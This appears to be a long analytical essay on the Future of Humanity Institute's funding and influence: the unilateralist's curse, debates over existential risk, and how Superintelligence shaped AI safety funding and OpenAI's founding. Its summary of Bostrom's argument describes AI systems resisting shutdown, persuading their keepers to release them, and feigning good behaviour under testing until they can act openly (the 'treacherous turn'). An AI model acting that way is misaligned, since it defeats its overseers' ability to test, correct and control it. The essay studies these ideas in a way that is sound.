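Adding careful, well-meaning people makes the outcome worse when each can act alone, but better when they vote. This is hard to see without the arithmetic. Nobody in the example is selfish or biased towards going ahead. For five people acting independently to pose the same 10% risk as one, each would have to cut their error rate from 10% to about 2%.

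The result depends on the mistakes being independent. If all five actors relied on the same faulty report, they would all be wrong together, and both figures would be 10% however many actors there were. In real cases, the mistakes are usually partly independent.

In the paper's model, each actor sees the project's true value plus a random error, and acts if the result is positive. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of four actors will mistakenly go ahead. Actors who know how many others face the same choice can sometimes correct for this without a meeting or a vote, by requiring a higher estimated value before they act. Under the paper's assumptions about how good projects usually are, the best threshold for each actor is one standard deviation above neutral when there are four actors, and 0.54 when there are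 two.

The same mathematics applies when any one actor can block a good project. If each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had a 10% chance of wrongly vetoing a good resolution, 41% of good resolutions would fail.

The structure of the unilateralist's curse model comes from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Economists call this the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2016), a reply by a colleague at FHI, opens with this comparison. Economists had been writing about the winner's curse since at least 1984, so anyone who knew the auction literature could have applied it to decisions about the common good. No earlier application of this kind seems to be well known, which suggests that no one else was about to make it.

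The dates also fit FHI's early funding. Armstrong wrote a note on the subject in 2012, and *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an FHI working paper, set out the argument. The published version's acknowledgements include the Oxford Martin School and the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. FHI's donors must therefore share the credit, but they have a better claim to have paid for this concept than for any other in the table.

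In response to the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people should be less willing to act alone when any one of them could act for the whole group. This may not be good advice. They admitted that history does not clearly support it. Much progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had imagined a vote among everyone with access to them. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this admission as evidence against the paper's argument.

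"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives two answers to the objection that unilateral action has often done good. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who did damage. Deference to authority may also have been so strong in earlier centuries that extra unilateral action was a useful correction, whereas scientists today win prizes for being first. Both answers are plausible, but the paper supports neither with a count of good and bad unilateral acts. Its mathematics shows that the bias exists when people judge independently and act on their own judgment, but not whether a particular profession is, on balance, too bold or too timid.

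However, the model does give a reason to distrust one of Bostrom's earlier recommendations. In 2002 he argued that a powerful nation or coalition should be ready to act unilaterally, even with a pre-emptive strike, if another country were about to let a world-destroying technology spread. If several powerful nations followed that advice and each might misread the threat, a needless strike would be much more likely than any one of them supposed. FHI's research had produced a tool for criticising its founder's earlier work.

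### What the later money added

The 2002 paper already contained a version of the vulnerable world hypothesis, limited to nanotechnology. Bostrom predicted there that nanotechnology designs would reach hostile states, hate groups and eventually "lone psychopaths", and that the only option would be to stop them spreading until defences were ready. The computer scientist Bill Joy had attracted attention with similar fears in *Wired* in 2000. The 2019 paper generalised these worries about particular inventions into a hypothesis about invention itself, and people could then debate what it implied for surveillance and world government.

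It is also the only concept in the table that appeared after Open Philanthropy's first grant to FHI in September 2016. Three of the nine predate the institute, and the other five appeared while it was funded by the Martin School, Amlin, academic grants and private donors. Most of the new concepts therefore appeared under the early funders, at a much lower cost.

The later grants were not wasted, since Open Philanthropy was paying more for biosecurity, AI governance and the training of young researchers than for new concepts. FHI also continued to produce concepts that the table omits, such as structured transparency, the idea that well-designed technology can let people use information for an agreed purpose without exposing the rest. But the pattern fits Open Philanthropy's suspicion that much of the institute's best work depended on Bostrom, and funding junior staff could not give him more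 time.

### How the concepts spread

FHI's strongest claim to credit is for making these ideas widely used. In 2002, Bostrom published a paper on existential risk in a web journal that came out of the transhumanist movement, which favours using technology to radically improve human beings. He complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks, and guessed that a million dollars could make a vast difference to the amount of research. FHI's first grants from the Martin School, totalling £1.3 million, in effect tested that guess.

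An Oxford institute could spread these concepts in ways that a single philosopher with a web page could not. FHI started the group blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006. LessWrong grew out of it and became a forum where many people who later worked on AI safety first met these ideas. The 2008 conference brought together researchers on asteroids, nuclear war, pandemics and AI who had little reason to meet otherwise. FHI staff then took the vocabulary to governments. Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord wrote about existential risk for the British government's chief scientific adviser in 2014, and FHI joined a workshop with Finland's foreign ministry that led to a report on the diplomacy of existential risk. Ord's *The Precipice* later brought the subject to a wide readership.

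Even so, the ideas might have become well known without FHI. Yudkowsky was writing about AI independently, and Rees had a larger audience than Bostrom. But other people's books would have spread the subject under other names, and probably with less emphasis on permanent loss short of extinction. FHI probably brought a particular way of thinking into general use some years early. A donor who values that should credit FHI with those extra years rather than with the concepts' existence.

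People who adopt a concept also sometimes change its meaning or leave out its original conclusion. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers now often use the phrase for the loss from never expanding into space, whereas Bostrom used it for the loss from delay. Ough keeps the original meaning, but suggests that people who take the argument seriously could see Oxford's bureaucratic slowness as a profound wrong. That view leaves out the later part of the paper, where Bostrom argues that safety matters far more than speed.

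### The case that the framework did harm

Some critics think the spread of this vocabulary was a bad thing. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom set the bar for existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and so pushed historical violence on a planetary scale into a lesser category. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote that, for humanity as a whole, even the worst disasters of the past are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". S. J. Beard and Émile Torres took the title of their history of the field, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, from that sentence.

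Bostrom anticipated part of this objection. He wrote in the same paper that calling a catastrophe endurable does not make it acceptable or minor, and his definition covers oppression if it is global and permanent. This is a sufficient answer logically, but a category can influence which problems get attention even when its author denies that it ranks suffering. For example, a donor who funds only existential risks will give nothing to prevent a genocide that humanity would survive.

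Torres has become the best-known critic of the field. They argue that measuring everything against an enormous possible future makes present suffering look trivial and could excuse violence for the sake of people who do not yet exist. The second concern is plausible, since Bostrom wrote in his passage on pre-emptive strikes that preventing humanity's destruction overrides the usual moral prohibition on violating national sovereignty.

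Bostrom qualified this argument, however. He presented maximising the chance of avoiding existential disaster as a rule of thumb, and said that there are clearly other moral objectives. In the 2003 paper, he also considered the view of someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. If none of them will live to benefit from settling space, extinction would mean that each of the six billion people then alive lost about 40 years of life. He thought preventing this would be very important, but in the same broad range as tackling poverty, hunger and disease. Existential risk overwhelms every other cause only with further assumptions about the value of creating new lives, or about present people living long enough to benefit from settling space.

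Torres also disputes that settling space would be good, and expects it to lead to conflict and suffering. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, accepts that any long-term strategy should consider the risk of vast suffering, but finds Torres's picture of a war of all against all unpersuasive. It also warns that taking such scepticism too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. The dispute matters for the return on FHI's funding because, if a large future would contain more misery than happiness, securing it could do harm.

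A related complaint concerns transhumanism. In April 2024 the *Guardian* published an article on FHI's legacy with "eugenics on steroids" in its headline. The critics have some basis in the 2002 paper here too, because Bostrom counted it as an existential disaster if humanity never develops into "posthumanity", a society of beings with greatly enhanced minds and bodies. By 2013 he was writing of technological maturity instead. This change, which came during FHI's years, made the concept usable by more people, because those who don't want to become posthuman can accept the new wording more easily. Under it, a permanently low-technology world is still a catastrophe, even if its inhabitants are content.

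Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a broader criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the study of human extinction had become tied to a "techno-utopian" outlook that few people share, and that a small, unrepresentative group should not decide which risks the whole world runs. They wanted researchers to separate the field from that outlook and involve far more people.

FHI's work partly answers Cremer and Kemp. Its researchers wrote at length about how to act when people disagree about morality, and Drexler spent years there criticising the idea that advanced AI must take the form of an agent with goals. Bostrom and colleagues considered whether everyone affected by a dangerous project should have a vote on it, not just the few actors able to carry it out, but they left the question open. Writing about other people's views doesn't give those people a say, so Cremer and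 Kemp's criticism of who takes part in the field still stands.

It is harder to tell how much of any harm FHI's funders caused. Before the institute opened, Bostrom had already published the passages that critics quote most often, so the funders deserve neither credit for inventing the concept of existential risk nor blame for its definition. They are responsible, for good or ill, for helping one version of the subject become the standard one. Without an institute at Oxford, the study of human extinction might have grown more slowly, out of nuclear disarmament, climate science or disaster planning. It would probably have paid more attention to politics and to people already suffering, and might have taken much longer to consider AI.

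## How Superintelligence was written and whom it reached

In 2009, Bostrom began a book on existential risk, with chapters on AI, bioengineering and nanotechnology. As the AI chapter grew, he came to find several of the others less compelling. According to *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, he eventually pasted the AI chapter into a new file, which became *Superintelligence*. Oxford University Press published the book in the summer of 2014.

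No funder had asked for a book about AI. The Martin School's second grant, from 2012, was for the study of "long-range technological change", a topic broad enough to cover whatever Bostrom found most important. A grant tied to his original outline might have made it harder for him to abandon most of its chapters.

### What FHI supplied, and what it cost

FHI paid Bostrom's salary and did not require its researchers to teach. Ough reports that staff seldom disturbed Bostrom once he had gone into his office. Colleagues in a study group on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) discussed his drafts and wrote their own papers on related questions. Two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, joined FHI while he was writing.

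The institute's conferences presented Bostrom's ideas to people who mattered later. In January 2011, more than three years before the book was published, FHI circulated an early manuscript at its first conference devoted to AI. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the new AI company DeepMind, spoke there. In September 2013, Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave the keynote at another conference FHI hosted. Sandberg records both events but does not claim that either one changed Hassabis's or Russell's mind.

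Donors' records do not separate the book from FHI's other work, so its estimated cost depends on how one divides about £4.4 million of recorded early income. Amlin's £0.9 million for insurance research is easy to exclude. The estimates below cover the five years to mid-2014. They assume that Bostrom cost £100,000 a year with overheads, that his colleagues' help amounted to one full-time researcher for three years at £70,000, and that £100,000 of conference spending supported the book.

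| What counts as the book's cost | Amount | Share of the £4.4m |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's post only | £0.5m | 11% |
| His post, colleagues' help and conferences | £0.8m | 18% |
| All Martin School and private money for those years | £2.2m | 50% |

The last figure spreads each grant evenly over its term. It is certainly too high, because the same money paid for unrelated work, including Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's study of how many jobs computers could automate. The lowest figure leaves out people whose criticism probably improved the book. A fair estimate is about £0.8 million, a little under a fifth of the recorded income.

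### The argument

Khatchadourian thought that the book was not meant to be deeply original, and that Bostrom had brought the rigour of analytic philosophy to a "messy corpus of ideas". The book's main argument has five steps.

Bostrom begins with the ways superintelligence might arise. Programmers could write an AI, or scientists could scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer. People could also become cleverer through genetic selection, connect their brains to machines, or organise themselves into better networks. He expects machines to go furthest in the end, because they can run faster and grow larger than brains. The variety of routes matters to his argument because failure on one would not rule out the others.

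The second step concerns the speed of the change from roughly human ability to superintelligence, which he calls the takeoff. He expresses it as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do most of the work, the effort grows slowly. Once the system does most of the work on itself, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Writing I for intelligence and R for recalcitrance, with c a constant, this gives:

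dI/dt = cI / R

If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. A system that doubles its ability in the first six months will be about 1,000 times as capable after five years (2¹⁰). But if R rises in proportion to intelligence, because every gain makes the next one harder, the system adds the same amount every six months and is 11 times as capable after five years. The case for an explosive takeoff therefore depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Bostrom could not measure this, but he considered a takeoff lasting decades unlikely. He also told Khatchadourian that the brains of a "village idiot" and a genius are almost identical. An AI might therefore cross the whole range of human ability quickly, and slow progress before then might alarm nobody.

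A fast takeoff could give the first system a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. If the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival, a ten-year takeoff would leave the rival only slightly behind throughout, but a one-week takeoff would be over long before the rival's began. Humanity's future would then depend largely on the goals of a single machine.

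Bostrom then applies the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, which imply that such a machine could have harmful goals and would probably resist being turned off. He illustrates this with Eurisko, a program from 1981 that taught itself a naval war game. It won a national tournament with a fleet of small ships that could not move, most of which were there to absorb enemy fire. After the organisers changed the rules, it won again by sinking its own damaged ships. Eurisko pursued the objective its programmer had given it by methods no human player would have chosen.

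The last step is the control problem, which is how to make sure a superintelligent machine does what people want. One approach is to limit what the machine can do, for example by cutting it off from the internet, but a clever enough system might persuade its keepers to release it. Another is to give it good goals, but someone has to specify them correctly. Testing may not reveal a mistake, because a system with bad goals would have a reason to behave well until it was too powerful to stop. Bostrom calls its later switch to pursuing those goals openly the treacherous turn. He feared solving the control problem would take longer than building the AI.

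Language models have changed some of this. Bostrom wrote at length about the difficulty of putting a concept such as happiness into computer code, but language models learn what people mean by such words from enormous amounts of text. Brain scanning and genetic selection no longer look like serious competitors to AI as the first route to superintelligence. Leading models also need so much computing power, and competing companies follow each other so closely, that a small team is less likely to take the world by surprise. The speed of takeoff is still in dispute, because AI systems now do part of AI research. Better understanding of language has not solved the control problem, since Bostrom expected a superintelligence to understand what people wanted and worried that it might not care.

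### Who read it

The University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study that its philosophers submitted to the national assessment of university research, reports that *Superintelligence* sold more than 250,000 copies and was translated into 31 languages. Universities that do better in this assessment receive more money, so Oxford had a reason to present the book's influence generously. The case study also states that the book reached over seven million people, apparently the sum of 4.8 million views of Bostrom's TED talk on the TED website and 2.2 million on YouTube. Some people will have watched twice, and many viewers probably never opened the book.

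The label "New York Times bestseller" also needs some qualification. The book ranked 17th on the newspaper's specialised list of bestselling science books for August 2014, according to Wikipedia's *Superintelligence* article. That is still very good for a dense work of philosophy from a university press.

On 3 August Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduced this message and another in which Musk hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". ABC News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014) gave an American release date four weeks after his recommendation, so some of the book's early sales were probably due to Musk.

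In a 2015 blog post, Sam Altman also praised *Superintelligence*, calling it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. He was then the new head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and he co-founded OpenAI later that year. Bill Gates said in a March 2015 interview that he would "highly recommend" the book. Bostrom gave a talk at DeepMind in September 2014 and briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015.

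Public praise is weaker evidence of influence than a decision that somebody made because of the book. The table separates them.

| Reader or audience | Read the book | Praised it | Acted because of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Yes | Yes | Possibly, but he gave another reason |
| Altman | Probably | Yes | Not stated |
| Gates | Probably | Yes | Not stated |
| Miles Brundage, academic reviewer | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
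| UN committee | Unknown | No record | No record |
| Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy | Yes | Yes | Yes, in part |

Brundage's case shows how hard it is to tell whether reading the book led someone to act. He first submitted his review, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), in September 2014, when he was at Arizona State University. By 2018 he was a researcher at FHI. The book may have drawn him there, but he was probably already interested in AI risk, since he reviewed the book within weeks of its publication.

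Oxford's case study mentions dozens of members of the public who said the book had changed their view of AI, including one who wanted to change fields and work on the control problem. These comments are evidence that the book could change people's minds, but they cannot show how often it did so among a quarter of a million buyers.

Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that it was ridiculous to discuss such things when AI was "eons away". Their objection was mostly about timing, and readers who shared Etzioni's timetable could think Bostrom's book was correct and still see no reason to act on it. Etzioni accepted that his field would one day have to face deep philosophical questions, and had written briefly about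 them decades before.

### Whether it brought in money

FHI's own income grew after the book came out, or, as Sandberg puts it, "after the success of *Superintelligence*". The usual evidence that the book increased funding for the field as a whole is Musk's gift of $10 million in January 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded. Musk had recommended the book five months earlier, so it is natural to connect the two.

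The events in between weaken the connection. The Future of Life Institute held its opening event in May 2014, before the book appeared, according to Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*. In early January 2015 it brought AI researchers, lawyers and economists to Puerto Rico for a private conference, in which Musk and Bostrom took part. Many leading researchers signed an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial", and Musk's gift became public ten days after the conference.

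Musk gave the letter as his reason for the donation. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said in the announcement, adding that he agreed with them (reprinted in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, 2015). Tegmark later accepted an interviewer's description of the gift as a result of the conference (IEEE Spectrum, *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*). Neither account is neutral, because the Future of Life Institute had organised both the conference and the letter, and a donor announcing a large research programme has good reason to cite scientists instead of a philosopher.

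Musk had other sources for his concern. He had already invested in Vicarious, a company trying to build human-level AI, as International Business Times' *Elon Musk* noted at the time of his tweet. In 2014 he also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a popular book with a similar warning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*. By the time of the gift he was an adviser to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose staff announced his donation in CSER (2015). *Superintelligence* probably strengthened a worry he already had. It may also have helped the conference succeed by giving participants a common set of arguments to discuss.

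In 2009 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist who was then president of the main professional association for AI, gathered colleagues at Asilomar in California to consider the field's long-term consequences. Most doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. Bart Selman, who helped organise the panel, remembered the mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". Six years later, many prominent researchers signed a letter about safety.

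*Superintelligence* appeared between the two meetings, but so did most of the early successes of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on huge amounts of data. In late 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio predicted that it would be at least twenty years before a machine could describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs. Russell told Khatchadourian that almost every colleague he had spoken to had seen progress they "just didn't expect". Researchers who had dismissed the subject because AI seemed far away now had a reason to reconsider, whether or not they had read Bostrom, and the book had the advantage of being already available when they did.

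Musk's money paid for 37 research projects in 2015, and Open Philanthropy added more, according to Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. FHI helped assess the applications and received part of the money. The number of applicants does not measure the book's influence, since scientists will apply for grants on subjects they had not considered urgent before.

Open Philanthropy provides better evidence. In August 2015, when it explained why it had chosen AI risk as an area for grants, it recommended reading *Superintelligence* and cited Bostrom's work throughout. A year later Karnofsky named the book as one of the things that had convinced him that the risk was important. Before the book came out, he had studied the best-known earlier arguments in detail and remained sceptical. In 2012 he published a long critique of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),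 which Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded to work on AI risk, and explained why he would not recommend donating to it.

An Open Philanthropy programme officer went further in a statement for Oxford's case study in 2020, writing that Bostrom's work had directly influenced the organisation's decisions and that his paper on astronomical waste had played an important part in its early interest in the long-run future. Oxford had requested the statement, and Open Philanthropy was by then FHI's largest funder, so neither side had much reason to play down the connection. Karnofsky's public account from 2016 is more persuasive because he was explaining a change in his own views.

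By the time of the case study, Open Philanthropy had committed about $115 million since 2015 to reducing risks from advanced AI, or roughly $20 million a year. If the book brought forward the decision to fund this work by a year, the field received about $20 million that would otherwise have arrived later or not at all. Even if the book deserves credit for only a quarter of that sum, the amount is several times its estimated cost of £0.8 million. However, Open Philanthropy would have spent the $20 million on something else, perhaps health in poor countries, and the benefit of that spending has to be subtracted from the book's.

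### Who else would have carried the message

Others were warning about AI independently of Bostrom. Yudkowsky and MIRI had been publishing warnings for years, and Barrat's book came out in 2013. In May 2014 Stephen Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote a newspaper article about the dangers of AI. Khatchadourian describes Hawking as echoing the warning in *Superintelligence*, but the article came out before the book. Digital Trends also mentioned Hawking's warnings when it reported Musk's tweet. DeepMind's founders had shown concern too when they sold the company to Google in early 2014, requiring an ethics board and a ban on using their work for espionage or defence.

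Barrat's book is the nearest thing to a test of how the same warning would have fared from another writer. It appeared less than a year before Bostrom's and addressed the same public, and Musk recommended both. Yet nobody seems to credit Barrat's with changing a major funder's mind. A popular book by a documentary maker could alert readers to the problem, but it did not give sceptical academics a detailed argument to answer. Yudkowsky had detailed arguments, but he had no university post and published much of his work on blogs. *Superintelligence* combined detailed arguments with the authority of an Oxford professor and a respected press.

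Russell could have supplied that combination. He had more standing among AI researchers than Bostrom, and in 2019 he published *Human Compatible*, a book on the control problem. He might have written it sooner if *Superintelligence* had not been published. But he had some ties to FHI. He had spoken at its 2013 conference, and in 2015 Khatchadourian described him as one of Bostrom's most vocal supporters in AI. Hassabis had also attended the event where FHI circulated the draft. These meetings did not depend on the publication of *Superintelligence*, but they might not have happened without FHI.

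Even without *Superintelligence*, progress in AI would eventually have made the subject hard to ignore. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go in 2016, and ChatGPT brought language models to the general public in late 2022. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the creators of deep learning, already doubted that people could control something more intelligent than themselves, but he told Bostrom that he did not expect AI before 2070. He became prominent for his public warnings about the risks in 2023, after language models had convinced him, as no book of philosophy could have, that such systems could arrive much sooner.

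These alternatives suggest the gap might have lasted anywhere from a few months to five years. The Future of Life Institute would probably have held its conference anyway, and a letter from leading researchers might have brought in Musk's money on almost the same date. In that case, funders could have become interested within about six months of when they did. If it had taken AlphaGo's victory to interest them, the delay might have been about two years. If the field had needed a serious book by someone with Russell's standing, it could have been five.

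Giving these delays probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20% produces an average of two years:

(0.4 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 2) + (0.2 × 5) = 2.0

The probabilities are guesses, and half of the average comes from the least likely case. A reader who rules out a five-year gap and divides the probability equally between the other two cases would get 1.25 years. The average also hides large differences between audiences. The book probably made a difference of months at most for people who already read Yudkowsky. Open Philanthropy might have waited much longer without it, given how unconvinced Karnofsky had been in 2012.

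Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence since the 1990s, so he would probably have written something on the subject without FHI. In an ordinary academic job, with students to teach and journal articles to publish, he might have written a shorter book or finished it later. If there was an even chance that he would have written an equally influential book on time anyway, FHI's early funders could claim credit for about one of the two years for the book itself, plus whatever difference their conferences made to Russell, Hassabis and others before it was published.

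## Whether Superintelligence made AI development safer or more dangerous

FHI's early funders can perhaps claim that *Superintelligence* brought serious attention to AI risk forward by about a year, but it is less clear that this made AI development safer. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, two of the book's most prominent admirers, co-founded OpenAI within eighteen months of its publication, and OpenAI went on to build some of the most powerful AI systems in the world.

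The argument that the book did harm has four steps:

- The book persuaded wealthy technologists that superintelligence was possible, and that whoever built it first might dominate the world.
- That belief helped lead them to found OpenAI.
- OpenAI made its competitors develop AI faster.
- Faster and more competitive development raised the risk of a catastrophe.

The idea in the book most likely to encourage a race is that the first team to develop superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage. A 2024 Quillette article compared it with Vladimir Putin's remark to students in 2017 that the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Bostrom meant the idea as a warning, but it also gives teams a reason to try to be first. This is an example of what he called an attention hazard in his 2011 paper on information hazards, the risk that drawing attention to a powerful idea will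 increase the danger, even if people already know the idea.

### What OpenAI's founders read and wrote

Altman was using Bostrom's kind of argument by early 2015. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, the blog post in which he praised the book, he wrote that a machine might kill everyone without being evil, while pursuing some other goal, since most goals could make use of resources that people need. This is the instrumental convergence thesis in everyday language. A forum post that reproduces both parts of Altman's essay calls them some of the clearest warnings from anyone at a company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

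Three months later, Altman proposed a course that Bostrom had not recommended. On 25 May 2015 he emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He therefore thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of emails made public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts. In June, Altman proposed building the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", and Musk agreed. They also had a letter about regulation, but Altman suggested waiting to release it until the new laboratory was under way.

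The founders clearly feared powerful AI in the wrong hands, but their emails do not show where the fear came from. None of the messages up to March 2018 mentions *Superintelligence*. This is only weak evidence against the book's influence, because Altman had already recommended it publicly and most of the emails are about money, recruitment and control of the company.

OpenAI's founders mentioned DeepMind repeatedly in their messages. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In September 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that he feared Demis Hassabis might create one. Tom's Hardware concluded from these messages that DeepMind's success was probably one of the major reasons for founding OpenAI.

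Altman's interest in AI also seems to be older than *Superintelligence*. He sold his first company, Loopt, in 2012, two years before the book came out. According to Babel's extract from Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024), a history of the contest between OpenAI and DeepMind, he then took a year off and read dozens of books, on subjects from nuclear engineering to AI.

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic. But if he meant it, the ideas that mattered most to him were circulating before Bostrom's book and could have reached him without it.

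### The advice they did not take

If OpenAI's founders got their fear from Bostrom, they ignored much of what readers took to be his advice. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) read *Superintelligence* as arguing that governments should regulate advanced AI heavily and might even restrict it to a small group of approved researchers. OpenAI began with nearly the opposite plan. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy at its launch that the founders had considered whether the world should have many AIs or few, and thought that "probably many is good". Altman wanted the technology to be freely available.

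Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quoted that interview and criticised the plan within days. In January 2016 somebody sent Musk the post, and he forwarded it to his colleagues. Sutskever fairly summarised its objection that if AI improves very suddenly, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough hardware. He replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk agreed. In a 2017 paper on openness, Bostrom raised the related problem that sharing research could keep competitors so close together that any that paused for safety would fall behind.

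The book is therefore not responsible for everything its readers later did. They accepted its account of what was at stake, but they feared Google for their own reasons and chose a strategy that Bostrom had not proposed. The harm that readers do by misusing a book still counts in V₁, however, so a donor needs to know whether the same people would have founded the same company without it. The emails suggest that they probably would have.

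### The race before OpenAI

Hassabis and his partners founded DeepMind in 2010 to build general AI. Google, one of the world's richest corporations, bought it in early 2014, a few months before *Superintelligence* appeared.

The book cannot have caused any of that, although DeepMind's founders knew the ideas behind it. Shane Legg wrote a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* in 2008, and Hassabis spoke at FHI's conference in 2011. DeepMind's history therefore suggests that people can take superintelligence seriously and respond by trying to build it, even without Bostrom's book. At most, the book helped turn an effort with one clear leader into a contest between two.

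Other companies and countries also had reasons to compete. In early 2016, according to Brockman, Facebook was paying $800,000 a year to a researcher OpenAI hoped to hire. In July 2017 Musk sent his colleagues an article about China's plan to lead in AI by 2030. Six months later the researcher Andrej Karpathy told him that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading conference, compared with 20 to 30 from each of the top universities. Companies already had good commercial reasons to develop systems that could recognise speech, translate text or choose advertisements. These incentives could have started a race without *Superintelligence*.

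OpenAI was also too small at first to put much pressure on Google. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI said that as a non-profit it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Karpathy estimated that DeepMind's operating expenses were about $250 million in 2016 alone, excluding computing costs. Musk thought OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

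Open Philanthropy also funded OpenAI, awarding it $30 million in 2017. This grant may be a firmer link between Superintelligence and OpenAI than any of the founders' emails, because the book had helped persuade Holden Karnofsky to take Bostrom's warning seriously. The grant helped pay for the laboratory, but it was also meant to influence OpenAI's approach to safety, and it gave Karnofsky a seat on the board. When the founders considered setting up a for-profit company that September, one of Musk's advisers reported that "Holden" was "irked" and might offer more money if OpenAI remained a non-profit.

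OpenAI's main effect on the pace of development came later. According to expanding.mind's outline of Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of the company, Musk's departure and the cost of computing pushed OpenAI into a capped-profit structure and a $1 billion deal with Microsoft. ChatGPT followed and reached 100 million users in two months. Google had demonstrated its LaMDA chatbot in 2021 but had not released it to the general public. After ChatGPT, Google hurried to bring out a competitor. OpenAI probably accelerated products and investment more than the underlying science, much of which Google's own researchers had published.

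If there was a one-in-ten chance that nobody would have founded OpenAI without *Superintelligence*, and OpenAI brought dangerous AI forward by two years, then the book brought it forward by an expected ten weeks or slightly more. If the chance was one in two, the expected effect would be a year. Both the probability and the two years are guesses, but the founders' preoccupation with Google makes the lower probability more plausible.

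### Whether a faster race is a more dangerous one

Competition raises the risk if it makes companies skip precautions. A laboratory can test a system for ten months and still release it first if it is a year ahead of its nearest rival, but not if it is only two months ahead. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (2026) compares this pressure to Boeing's when it hid the 737 Max's limitations while trying to catch up with Airbus. Biologists agreed on rules for recombinant DNA in the 1970s, but they were scientific rivals, and the article argues that commercial rivals rarely hold back.

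Musk thought the greater danger was that one company would win. In April 2016 he wrote that nobody should have sole control of such a powerful technology, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI". Bostrom shared this reasonable worry. But while a race can reduce the risk that one company will rule the world, it can also make it more likely that somebody will build a system that nobody can control.

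Which of these dangers matters more depends on how hard the control problem is. If it is very hard, competition mostly reduces the time available to solve it. Brockman put this view well in January 2018: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." If the problem is easy, the main concern is who gives the machines orders, and having several competing laboratories may be an advantage.

Releasing systems early could also make AI development safer, because the public can learn from the mistakes of weak systems before strong ones arrive, and researchers can test their methods on real models. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, became worried because of language models that already existed. If OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, companies might have kept comparable systems to themselves until they were much more capable. This argument is strongest if progress is gradual, and weak if the gap between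 a harmless system and an uncontrollable one is small.

### The case for benefit

People who think *Superintelligence* did good argue that it drew researchers into AI alignment, led laboratories to take precautions, and persuaded governments that the subject was serious. The evidence for these causal claims has much the same gaps as the evidence for harm.

OpenAI's early emails show that its founders thought about safety before they had built anything. In June 2015 Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In November he planned to require the board's consent, in the bylaws, for the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and to refer to this rule in researchers' contracts. In 2018 Brockman wanted the company to put more effort into "the safety/control problem" and to refuse to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". Bostrom had used the phrase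 "control problem" throughout *Superintelligence*.

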